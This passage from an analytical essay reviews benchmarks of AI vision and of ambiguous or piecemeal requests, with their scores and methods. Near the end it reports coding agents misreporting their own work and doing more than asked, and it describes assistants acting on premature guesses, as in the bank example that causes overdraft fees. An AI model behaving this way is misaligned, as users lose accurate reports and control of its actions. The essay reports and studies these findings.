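Allowing several attempts also helps a model that guesses. The fox question lists five directions the fox might be looking. A model that picked one at random would have a 20 per cent chance of being right on a single attempt, but a 49 per cent chance of being right at least once in three.

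A person usually asks a question only once. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how much difference this makes, because it reports both the average score for a single attempt and the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts. Its questions are ones that students had seen chatbots fail. On those with images, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.7 per cent, but it got 74.4 per cent right in at least one of four attempts. For the four strongest models on the image questions, the average was between 77 and 87 per cent of the any-of-four score. If GPT-6 Astra had a similar ratio on HumanSightBench, it would be right on a single attempt a little over half the time. This is only a rough guide, because the questions are different and allowing three attempts, as HumanSightBench does, raises a model's score slightly less than allowing four.

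A user cannot reach the pass@3 score by asking three times, because they would still have to know which answer to believe. When asked to count the matching rings, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. The correct count was 106.

### Following a rope

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller and much harder test called ActiveVision, whose 17 tasks are meant to require looking at a picture repeatedly. In one task, a realistic picture shows a tangled rope with a green "S" at one end and labelled points along its length. The task is to follow the rope from the S to the far end and list the labels in order. The three people who took the test got all five of these pictures right, while six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, got none right.

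A single wrong label makes the whole list count as wrong. A model that followed each step correctly 90 per cent of the time would complete a six-step path only about 53 per cent of the time, so a score of zero could hide a lot of correct tracing. To check, Zhang and colleagues took the three tasks that ask for an ordered list and counted how many steps were right before the first mistake, across 18 runs with different models and settings. Most lists went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none of the 270 was completely correct. The models typically lose track of the rope almost immediately but still produce a plausible list of labels.

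The researchers know the right answers because a program first draws each rope, maze or cluster of shapes from exact coordinates. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then redraws the result as a realistic scene, with instructions to keep all positions and labels. The redrawing could have made some of the recorded answers wrong, but the human scores suggest that it rarely did. The three participants scored 97.6, 96.5 and 94.1 per cent on the whole test, averaging 96.1 per cent, and took about 34 seconds per picture.

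The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 pictures, or 10.6 per cent, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three pictures. Each picture is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the order of the models means little. The human sample was also very small, at three people, but the gap between people and models is more than 85 points, too large for the exact human average to matter.

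More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 per cent with reasoning switched off and 10.6 per cent at the highest setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per picture. With reasoning off, it also scored 2.4 per cent when the team gave it only the questions, without the images.

This result is hard to compare with the 84 per cent that GPT-6 Astra scored on line tracing in HumanSightBench. ActiveVision did not include GPT-6 Astra, and it requires a complete list on a single attempt, while HumanSightBench asks for one short answer and allows three attempts. Comparing models within HumanSightBench is safer. On line tracing, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 25 questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 21. On counting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of 131 and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. Line tracing appears to be improving quickly, at least in its simpler forms, and counting more slowly.

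### Counting and comparing

In ActiveVision's eight counting tasks, each model's count fell further below the true number as that number rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the undercounting partly to incomplete scanning, where a model counts five or six of ten items and stops, and partly to merging neighbouring items into one. Models' errors on the rings in HumanSightBench only partly match this pattern, because some of the totals were far too high.

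Familiarity with the objects can't easily explain these errors. A model shown a cat with extra tails in CounterCount can answer with the usual number of tails, but there is no usual number of rings, or of patches on a cloth.

Models made a more lopsided error when they had to list the differences between two panels. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 almost always answered that there were no differences, so it missed every real one and never reported a false one. As with the paired text questions, a one-sided test would have hidden the error, because GPT-5.5 would have scored perfectly on identical panels alone.

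The ActiveVision tasks need no specialist knowledge, though few people regularly count tangled loops. Zhang and colleagues argue that each task isolates something people do in practice, such as counting the countries on a map or following a wire, and they accept that their pictures are synthetic. But the tasks test a few demanding operations on their own, and a model may need none of them to describe a holiday photograph.

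### When the model can run code on the picture

Many assistants can now write and run programs that separate colours or count connected areas in an image, so the model does not have to inspect it directly. Zhang and colleagues tested three such agents on the same 85 pictures. The agent built on Claude Fable 5 solved 43 of them (50.6 per cent), up from three without tools. The GPT-5.5 agent solved 32 (37.6 per cent) and the Claude Opus 4.8 agent 21 (24.7 per cent).

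This large improvement shows that a score without tools can badly underestimate what a product with tools can do. Code worked well for matching a shape against a template but poorly for following paths. Of the 25 pictures in the five path-following tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent solved one and the Claude Opus 4.8 agent solved three. All three agents failed every picture in which they had to count the separate loops in a tangle.

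The failures usually began with code that misread a realistic surface. In one picture, the agent had to list the coloured areas that a curve passes through. Its tracing program jumped to another strand at a crossing and then stopped too early, and the agent submitted the shortened route. In a maze of hedges, the program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and routed a path through it. The agents had produced images that marked these wrong routes, and a person would probably have noticed the mistakes at a glance.

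Agents also took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per picture, so few products would use them to answer a casual question.

Using code can also fail on written input. Santelmo and colleagues gave 11 models a Python environment for their text questions. Seven gained at least a couple of points, but GPT-5.4 fell from 78.9 to 73.6 per cent. In the failures they examined, the program was often correct, but the model had copied the text into it wrongly.

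### Questions that caught a chatbot once

Unlike Su and colleagues, Santelmo and colleagues started by collecting questions that models got wrong. In October 2025, they asked students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, for five questions each that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots failed. The students supplied about 287. The team then removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people, and clarified ambiguous wording. Of the remaining 235 questions, 108 are text only, 43 include an image, and 84 ask the model to draw something.

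GPT-5.5 answered 84.0 per cent of the text questions correctly and 58.7 per cent of those with an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good on text (83.3 per cent) and scored 66.9 per cent on images, although 43 questions are too few to be sure that it is better. The gap between text and images is only a rough measure of how much harder pictures are, because the two sets contain different kinds of question. One text question asks for three integers that satisfy an equation, and one image question asks for the shortest route through a network of weighted arrows. A model could get either wrong by miscalculating rather than misreading. The 21 questions about counting visible objects test more directly whether models misread pictures, and the best model answered 57 per cent of them correctly.

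GPT-5, one of the older models tested, was already available when the students looked for questions that chatbots got wrong. Yet it answered 70.6 per cent of the text questions and 37.8 per cent of the image questions correctly when the team ran it. The students may have used other models or settings, and the team may have removed the ambiguity that caused some errors. But some of the original failures were probably due to chance, since a model that is right 70 per cent of the time will still give a student a wrong answer to report fairly often. A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake likewise records one attempt, and the same chatbot may get the question right the next time.

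We can learn even less from a set of known failures than from a screened benchmark about how often models fail in ordinary use. If a student asks 50 questions and submits only the five that got bad answers, the submitted questions have an initial failure rate of 100 per cent, even though only 10 per cent of the answers were bad. Santelmo and colleagues say their questions may also be biased towards the weaknesses of the two models the students mainly challenged. No people took the test, so the claim that the questions are easy rests on the judgement of the students and the researchers.

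### How quickly BabyVision scores rose

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim in *BabyVision* that leading AI models do worse than small children on picture tests. They took about 100 images from books for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, searched the internet for similar ones, and compiled 388 questions of 22 types. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The questions avoid text and cultural knowledge as far as possible, and include finding the odd one out, matching an object to its shadow and counting blocks in a stack.

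The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, and adults scored 94.1 per cent. The model's score is an average over three runs rather than pass@3, which counts a question as correct if any of three attempts is right, so it is closer to what someone who asks once would get. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports 34.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On block counting, the best model scored 20.5 per cent and people scored 100 per cent. Adults also found some questions difficult, scoring 80 per cent on finding two identical items, compared with 14.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

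The comparison with children comes from a shorter version of the test, which 80 children took. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points. In the chart that The Decoder reproduces, three-year-olds scored about 40 per cent and twelve-year-olds about 88 per cent, so the results don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly.

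Scores rose within months. Qwen, Alibaba's model group, reports on its model card for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model from August 2026, that the model scores 65.7 per cent on BabyVision, or 85.6 per cent with "CI", which probably stands for a code interpreter. The previous model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 28.9 per cent without tools. If these figures are right, a small model now beats the best model of January by 16 points without tools and, with tools, comes within 9 points of adults.

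These scores call for caution because they are the developer's own, and the card doesn't say how many runs they average. One BabyVision author works at Alibaba, so the company has a connection to the test, though this may not have affected the results. More importantly, the other visual scores on the same card rose far less. Between the two 27B models, the BabyVision score rose by 36.8 points. The score on ERQA, a test of visual reasoning for robots, rose by only 3.0, although it had plenty of room to improve, and the score on a chart-reading test rose by 5.3. One would expect this pattern if the developer had trained the new model on puzzles like those in BabyVision. Such puzzles are not hard to obtain, since Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more to study the effects of training on them.

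Alibaba's models have evidently become much better at this broad type of question, though the jump on BabyVision alone probably overstates by how much. The older Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking scored 22.2 per cent on BabyVision and 32.4 per cent on HumanSightBench, whose results appeared after Qwen3.8-Max came out. Qwen3.8-Max scored 63.9 per cent on HumanSightBench, about twice the older model's score.

The card also lists a competitor, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 12.6 per cent on BabyVision without code. A rival company published that figure, but it is close to the 14.2 per cent that Chen and colleagues measured for the model's predecessor. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked among the best models on the car wash question and other tricky written questions like it, but a user who trusted it with pictures for that reason would have been making a mistake.

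### Ordinary photographs and documents

None of these four benchmarks comes close to providing what an estimate of everyday errors would need. The pictures would have to be ones that nobody chose for their difficulty, such as a random sample of people's own photographs, receipts and forms, and someone independent would have to check the answers.

On the same model card, however, Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.9 per cent on RealWorldQA, which it lists under real-world perception, and 91.1 on OmniDocBench, a test of document processing. Qwen gives scores of 73.9 and 86.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude therefore got nearly three quarters of the real-world questions right, although it got only about one BabyVision question in eight right. Childlike puzzles are a poor guide to how a model will handle a street scene, and the reverse is presumably also true.

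These figures are weak evidence because they come from a company promoting its own model, and the card includes no human scores for comparison. It also doesn't explain how the questions were chosen or what a point on the document test represents, so we can't calculate from the score of 91.1 what share of forms the model read without error.

The RealWorldQA score implies that a good small model still gets about one question in seven wrong. Some of those answers may be correct but marked wrong because of errors in the test's reference answers, which Qwen found and corrected in two other benchmarks on the same card.

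## Pictures that contradict expectation, and pictures that are missing

Most pictures show what one would expect, so a model can answer many questions about them without using much information from the picture. To find out how much a model relies on the picture, researchers either change the picture so that the usual answer is wrong, or leave it out and ask the question anyway.

### A rabbit with four ears

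*CounterCount* takes the first approach, with 554 pairs of pictures, each containing one normal picture and one altered one. The researchers made the pictures with a Google image generator and checked every pair by hand. They kept most counts small so that weak counting could not easily explain the models' errors.

The team's opening example is a rabbit with four ears. The model is asked how many ears the rabbit has and, under the team's rule for writing the options, can choose two, three, four or five. Four is correct. The team would call two a biased answer because it is the usual number, while three or five would be an ordinary miscount. With the normal picture, two is correct, and a model can reach it either by counting or by recognising a rabbit and recalling that rabbits have two ears. Only the altered picture can distinguish these methods, because they give different answers for it.

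People answered 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures correctly and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. The average for 16 models fell from 91.6 to 49.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the normal pictures, with 96.9 per cent, but got 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6 per cent. Fourteen of the 16 were open models, and the two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are not their developers' strongest models. All 16 models answered with reasoning switched off.

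The human scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people on each question, which makes people look more reliable than they are individually. Everyone who answered had passed a short trial that included altered pictures. If each person were right only 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. So the scores show that the pictures are clear, but not how often one person would be wrong.

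When models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced it a third of the time. The team concludes that models mostly recall the number instead of counting. The pictures with a part removed are stronger evidence for this than those with a part added. A model that overlooked an added tail would also report the usual number, but overlooking a leg can't explain an answer of four for a three-legged cat. Models gave the usual count 64 to 67 per cent of the time on pictures with a part removed, and 22 to 36 per cent of the time on pictures with extra parts.

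*Seeing What Is Actually There* found an even steeper drop on its own counting questions. GPT-5's score fell from 93.2 per cent on original pictures to 15.1 per cent on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.1 to 19.5 per cent. But on industrial pictures GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1 per cent) than on the originals (72.6 per cent), so altering a picture doesn't always mislead a model.

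### What prompts the usual answer

*CounterCount* tested whether a name such as "rabbit" in the question is enough to suggest two ears, by replacing such names with general words such as "animal". Accuracy hardly changed, so the models evidently recognise the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. A warning about digitally altered images, with an instruction to count only what is visible, raised it by the same amount. The warning made little difference to people, who scored 97.5 per cent without it and 97.8 per cent with it. Switching on reasoning added 3.8 points for the four models tested that way.

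The team also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word or image patch contributes when the model computes its next token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patches showing the parts to be counted received 35.2 per cent more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6 per cent. This alone doesn't show that low attention causes the errors, because some pictures may have more conspicuous ears, which would both draw attention and make counting easier.

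The researchers therefore increased the attention directly. If the patches with the ears hold a share w of the attention, and the researchers multiply their weight by α, the new share is

αw / (αw + 1 − w)

With w = 0.10 and α = 3, the share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The adjustment adds no information about the ears except their location, so an improvement suggests that the model already had the evidence and wasn't using it. Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, but only by 3.3 points on average, even though the team picked the best of 12 settings for each model. This supports the team's explanation for some of the pictures but is little evidence about the rest, where the image encoder may have lost the detail or the error may arise in a way that the adjustment does not affect.

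### A fourth stripe

If someone adds a fourth stripe to the three on an Adidas-like logo, a model will usually still count three. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five models on pictures of this kind: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set they averaged 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the familiar fact. On animals with one leg too many, they were right 2.1 per cent of the time. (The image generators had the same trouble. When the team asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew four.)

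The average of 17.05 per cent makes the models look better at counting than they were. It covers seven kinds of picture, including optical illusions, where the questions have yes-or-no answers and random guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored 50.9 per cent on the illusions and averaged 11.4 per cent on the other six kinds.

These errors are much more stable than the miscounted rings in HumanSightBench, for which GPT-6 Astra gave a different total on each attempt. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question. On average, 93 per cent of a model's answers to a question were the same, but only 18 per cent were correct. The models rated their own confidence at 91 per cent. Asking all five models to double-check raised accuracy by 2.7 points. A user who asks again will therefore usually get the same wrong number, and may reasonably but mistakenly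 take that as confirmation.

Removing the background helped far more. For photographs, the team cut the object out of its surroundings, and for flags and game boards it removed or changed the surrounding design. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14 per cent, while the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7 to 35.1 per cent. Accuracy rose only about half as much as familiar answers fell because the models gave other wrong answers more often. The surroundings prompted the familiar answer, but the models often couldn't count the stripes without them either.

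On the questions that the team analysed, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as models reasoned for longer, then declined. Familiar answers kept getting rarer, so the longest reasoning more often ended in some other wrong number. Vo and colleagues call this overthinking. But the models controlled how long they reasoned, so they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, in which case the length didn't cause the decline. They also often reasoned very little, and o3 skipped reasoning on 36 per cent of the questions. When o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time, but it used these tools on only 30 per cent of the questions.

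The newest models in the study did not do much better overall. Grok 4 scored 17.7 per cent and GPT-5 30.7 per cent. More than half of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini came from counting chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.7 per cent. It scored 4.8 per cent on animals with an extra leg.

The models tested in *CounterCount* are newer still, and they got about half of the altered pictures right. The pictures differ, so the higher score may not reflect rapid progress. Vo and colleagues added exactly one leg to each animal, whereas many of the *CounterCount* pictures have several extra parts, which are presumably easier to notice. The multiple-choice format explains little of the gap, since the newer models still averaged 46.8 per cent when they had to supply the number themselves.

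A model doesn't seem to need to be large to avoid this error. Moondream-2B, a tiny model that counts by marking the position of each item, got 74.4 per cent of the altered animals right. It got only 1.8 per cent of the game boards right, so it isn't a better model in general. But its success with legs shows that a model can avoid the error if it has to locate each leg before giving a total.

### No picture at all

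*MIRAGE* tested models with 200 questions about images but supplied no images. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and gave no hint that anything was missing. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

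The answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. Asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon, and each cited supposedly visible features.

The questions are realistic, because a model receives the same kind of request when an upload fails, and the useful response is to point out that no photograph arrived. They are arguably also misleading, since asking about "this photograph" implies that there is one. The wording did affect the rate, which rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models when the team added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. One weakness of the measurement is that GPT-5 marked all the answers, including its own.

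The team collected these rates through the programming interfaces that other companies' software uses. In the developers' own chat apps, models noticed the missing image more often, though the paper gives no rate. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the mirages back at similar rates. The 60 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to software that loses a customer's picture while forwarding it to a model, and is not an estimate of what happens when someone forgets to attach a photo in a chat app.

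### High scores without the images

The same researchers ran four models on six established benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the images or videos. On average, a model's accuracy without them was 70 to 80 per cent of its accuracy with them.

Lucky guesses account for part of the score that models keep without the images. MMMU-Pro, one of the general benchmarks, has college-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0 per cent correctly with the images and 47.9 per cent without them, so it kept 63 per cent of its score. Random guessing would get 25 per cent right, which is 33 per cent of GPT-5.1's score with the images.

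The rest may come from clues in the question, from general knowledge, or from having seen the question in training, since these benchmarks are public. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about their questions. The team also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it outscored radiologists on new questions from the same collection.

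GPT-5.1 also did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it answered as though it had the image. The team suspects that the model works differently in the two situations but has not identified the mechanism.

Models that can answer questions without images may still use the images when they have them. The team removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of 1,730. With the images, GPT-5.1 still got 67.1 per cent of these right, so it was clearly using them. But on a set of microscope questions, its score dropped from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent after the same filtering, which is no better than guessing. This difference was not apparent from the original scores on the two benchmarks.

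Testing models with altered or missing pictures helps show whether they use the image, because an expected answer looks the same either way. A model that always recalled the usual number of ears would score the same on normal rabbits with or without the pictures. Its explanations would not reveal this, because *MIRAGE* found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and descriptions of absent ones.

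### Is it reasonable to expect two ears?

Relying on expectation usually gives the right answer, and sometimes it is the best policy. Suppose one rabbit picture in 10,000 shows four ears, and a hasty observer mistakes two ears for four once in 100 pictures. When that observer seems to see four ears, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is a mistake, so the sensible answer is two. If a careful observer who makes that mistake only once in 100,000 pictures seems to see four ears, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the rabbit really has four. Expectation should therefore carry much less weight when a picture is clear enough to make such mistakes rare, and people found these pictures clear.

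People rely on expectation when they have little time to look. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds and asked how many legs each animal had.

| Viewing time | Altered animals counted correctly (per cent) | Usual count given (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0 | 17.5 |
| 1 second | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| 2 seconds | 93.8 | 5.0 |
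| Five models, no time limit | 2.1 | 94.1 |

When people saw a picture for 0.2 seconds, about 69 per cent of their wrong answers were the usual count, close to the 77 per cent for the models in *CounterCount*. People and models thus make a similar kind of mistake, but people stop making it once they have had a proper look, whereas extra reasoning and explicit warnings helped the models only slightly. The samples were small, with 16 to 28 people for each viewing time, and most participants were young graduates. But even the people who had the least time to look did far better than the models.

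How much these errors matter in practice depends on how often pictures are unusual. If one picture in 1,000 contradicted expectation, a model with the average scores in *CounterCount* would be right about 91.56 per cent of the time, instead of 91.60 per cent if every picture were normal, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But people don't choose their questions at random. Someone who asks how many stripes are on a second-hand shoe may suspect a counterfeit, and someone who asks whether a delivered chair has all its legs may think one is missing. The usual answer doesn't help in those cases, and the tests with removed parts suggest that models are especially likely to give it.

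None of this excuses the mirages. Expecting a rabbit to have two ears is usually right, but a model that supplies a licence plate number has no such expectation to rely on.

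## Tests of requests that leave something unsaid

A gap in a written request is harder for a model to notice than a missing photograph, because the request usually still makes sense. People leave such gaps because spelling everything out takes effort and they expect the reader to fill in the rest. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cite earlier work on public chat logs that found minor and severe gaps in equal proportions. Sometimes people leave a gap because they haven't yet decided what they want. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, note that software developers often change direction once they see what an assistant produces, and no reader could have worked out from the first message what they would end up wanting.

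### One request, three responses

Suppose a driver tells the assistant in a car, "Change my destination to Paris", and there are several routes. The assistant can respond in three ways:

- It can infer what the driver wants. It looks up the driver's stored preferences, finds that this driver always takes the fastest route, and proposes that one.
- It can ask. If it finds no stored preference, it lists the routes and lets the driver choose.
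- It can act on a guess. It picks a route, perhaps the fastest, and changes the navigation without checking.

The guess will often be right, since many drivers want the fastest route. But a driver who wanted to avoid tolls may not discover the mistake until the first toll booth. The best response to the same request may also differ between cars, because an assistant that can look up the missing information may not need to ask the driver for it.

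### An assistant in a car

The Paris request is adapted from an example in *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), which tests in-car assistants. Two of the three authors work at BMW. The model under test controls a simulated car through 58 tools, such as those for searching for routes or opening the sunroof, and must follow 19 rules. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the driver.

Fifty of the 240 tasks contain a deliberate ambiguity. The assistant can resolve some of these with information from the car, but for others it has to ask the driver. Under its instructions, it must look for the answer itself before asking. It fails if it acts on a wrong guess or asks about something it could have looked up. A wrong action counts as a failure even if the assistant corrects it later, because an unexpected change could distract the driver.

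Each model attempted every task three times. The main score, Pass^3, is stricter than pass@3 because it gives credit only if all three attempts succeed. This better reflects what a driver needs from an assistant used every day.

| Per cent of tasks | Ambiguous: right at least once in three | Ambiguous: right all three times | Clear: right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 46 | 80 |
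| GPT-5.2 | 70 | 42 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66 | 38 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 36 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 22 | 57 |

No model handled even half of the ambiguous tasks consistently. GPT-5 got 18 of the 50 right every time, 16 some of the time and 16 never. With an even chance on every task, it would have got only about six right every time and about six wrong every time. So it handled some ambiguities reliably and others hardly at all, and a driver who tried the assistant once or twice could easily misjudge it.

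Kirmayr and colleagues examined GPT-5's failures on tasks where its results were poor or varied between trials. They attribute about 90 per cent of its failures on the ambiguous tasks to premature action, which means acting before gathering the necessary information. This seems to include asking questions too early, because they say GPT-5 often made a best guess or asked the driver before checking the car's own data. Reasoning did not solve the problem, although models that reasoned first did better overall.

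In four of the 50 ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all five trials if the simulated driver had not made mistakes, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. The tasks have no human baseline because no people took the assistant's role. The newest model in the results is Claude Opus 4.6.

### Goals nobody asked for

An assistant that tries to infer what a person left out can also infer too much. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) illustrates hidden intent with a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account, causing overdraft fees.

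Their experiment, published in November 2026, used formal planning puzzles rather than bank customers. In one kind of puzzle, a robot stacks blocks. Suppose a person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's grip, but the robot has only the first goal. The model receives the robot's goal, the person's partly mistaken idea of the starting position, and the moves the person expects, in order. Some of those moves serve no purpose unless the person also wants the other two things. The model has to list all three goals and nothing else.

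Gemma-4-26B gave a fully correct list of the person's goals for 18 per cent of the puzzles and Qwen3.5-27B for 29 per cent, averaged over five kinds of puzzle. Gemma added at least one goal that the person did not have in 17 per cent of its answers, and Qwen in 11 per cent. No model asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told them to name the goals, so this is only weak evidence that they wouldn't ask a customer.

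Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models write questions, which a third model answered in the person's place. With the wording otherwise unchanged, the share of fully correct answers rose to 24 per cent for Gemma but fell to 24 per cent for Qwen. Both models also added unwanted goals more often, Gemma in 33 per cent of its answers and Qwen in 36 per cent. A second wording gave 27 and 41 per cent.

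Asking a question didn't always lead to a better interpretation, and the benefit varied a lot between puzzles. On the block puzzles, with the second wording, Gemma improved from 11 to 47 per cent. But the model that played the person sometimes listed every goal outright, which left nothing to infer, and at other times gave false information. The study doesn't separate these effects, so the extra goals may come from bad answers rather than from a tendency to read too much into good ones. The results are also weak evidence of how often an assistant would add goals to an everyday request, since few people describe their wishes as a formal planning problem.

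### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often supply missing details only after the assistant has replied. Laban and colleagues tested how this affects models by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One of these instructions is a school problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate of 20 an hour, then the target of 60, and finally the melting.

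The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 an hour. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three hours, then have to discard that answer when the detail arrives in the last message. A model that answers the first message has to invent every number.

The team prepared 600 instructions covering six tasks, including writing code, querying a database, solving school mathematics and summarising documents. They tested 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had ten conversations per instruction in each of three formats: the original instruction, the instruction split into a list of pieces in one message, and the pieces spread over several messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. The tests produced more than 200,000 conversations.

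Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction one piece at a time. On average, a model lost 39 per cent of the score it had achieved with the original instruction. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, a relative loss of 28 per cent, so the size of the loss depends on how one summarises the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3 per cent on mathematics and from 97.8 to 36.3 per cent on turning a request into commands for other software.

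Splitting an instruction may change its meaning. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reuses the 103 mathematics problems, excluded 17 of them because they duplicated earlier inputs or appeared to change meaning when split. But such changes can't account for most of the loss, because models that received all the pieces as a list kept 95 per cent of their original score.

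Laban and colleagues also measured how much the result varied between the ten conversations about the same instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability more than doubled. For the same split instruction, a good run scored about 50 points more than a bad one. The models could often still do the task, but a user couldn't count on getting a good run. Setting the randomness of GPT-4o's replies to zero cut its unreliability to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but left it at about 30 with split ones.

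The team traces the loss partly to models answering too early. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed full solutions, and then relied on those solutions when new facts arrived. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were on average a third longer than the other models' replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

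Another test suggests that the earlier exchange itself makes answers worse. After a split conversation, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, but it scored 90.9 per cent when it received the same list at the start of a conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports results for GPT-5-mini consistent with this, from a comparison that varied only whether the model could still see the earlier exchange. That study selected conversations that had mostly gone wrong, so its scores don't show how common the problem is. Still, someone whose chat has gone wrong will probably get better results by putting everything into one message in a new chat than by continuing to correct the old one.

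*Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced the main effect, with scores at least 31 per cent lower when instructions came in pieces. Further training closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap, though the smallest model then did somewhat worse on complete instructions. Newer models may therefore have less of this weakness.

It is unclear whether the loss in real use is larger or smaller than the original 39 per cent. Laban and colleagues think it is probably larger, because their simulated users always supplied all the facts in the end and never wandered off the subject. But these users also revealed at most one fact per message, which the team admits can seem unrealistic. Splitting the instruction into fewer pieces did not help much, though, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less reliable in a smaller test even when it came in only two parts.

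### What people complain about in real conversations

Misinterpretation was the largest category of reported failure in the real student conversations that Ojewale and colleagues collected, accounting for a third of the total. Students reported failure in 30 per cent of conversations with more than one prompt and 12 per cent of those with only one. This fits the results of Laban and colleagues but doesn't confirm them, because a bad first answer can also lead a student to write a second prompt.

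Tang and colleagues had far more data, from 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, which edit files and run commands. They used GPT-5.4 to search the logs for episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something, and to give each episode one or more labels.

| Type of complaint | Share of 16,118 episodes (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3 |
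| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6 |
| Code was faulty | 17.8 |
| Agent misjudged the project or system | 11.6 |
| Agent did more than the developer asked | 10.2 |
| Command or tool call was malformed | 2.9 |

Requests that left out something important led to 44 per cent of the misreadings. One developer asked for pagination and meant separate pages with links, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Both interpretations are reasonable, so if the agent made a mistake, it was only in not asking which one the developer meant.

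These shares are approximate. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' 84 per cent of the time for the type of problem and 72 per cent of the time for its cause. The table also has no separate line for forgetting, so an agent that lost track of an earlier instruction would presumably be counted under broken instructions, along with agents that ignored one they had just received. The logs of Jeong and colleagues do have a category for forgetting, but the team drew equal numbers of dialogues from most of its categories, so that sample can't show how common each one is.

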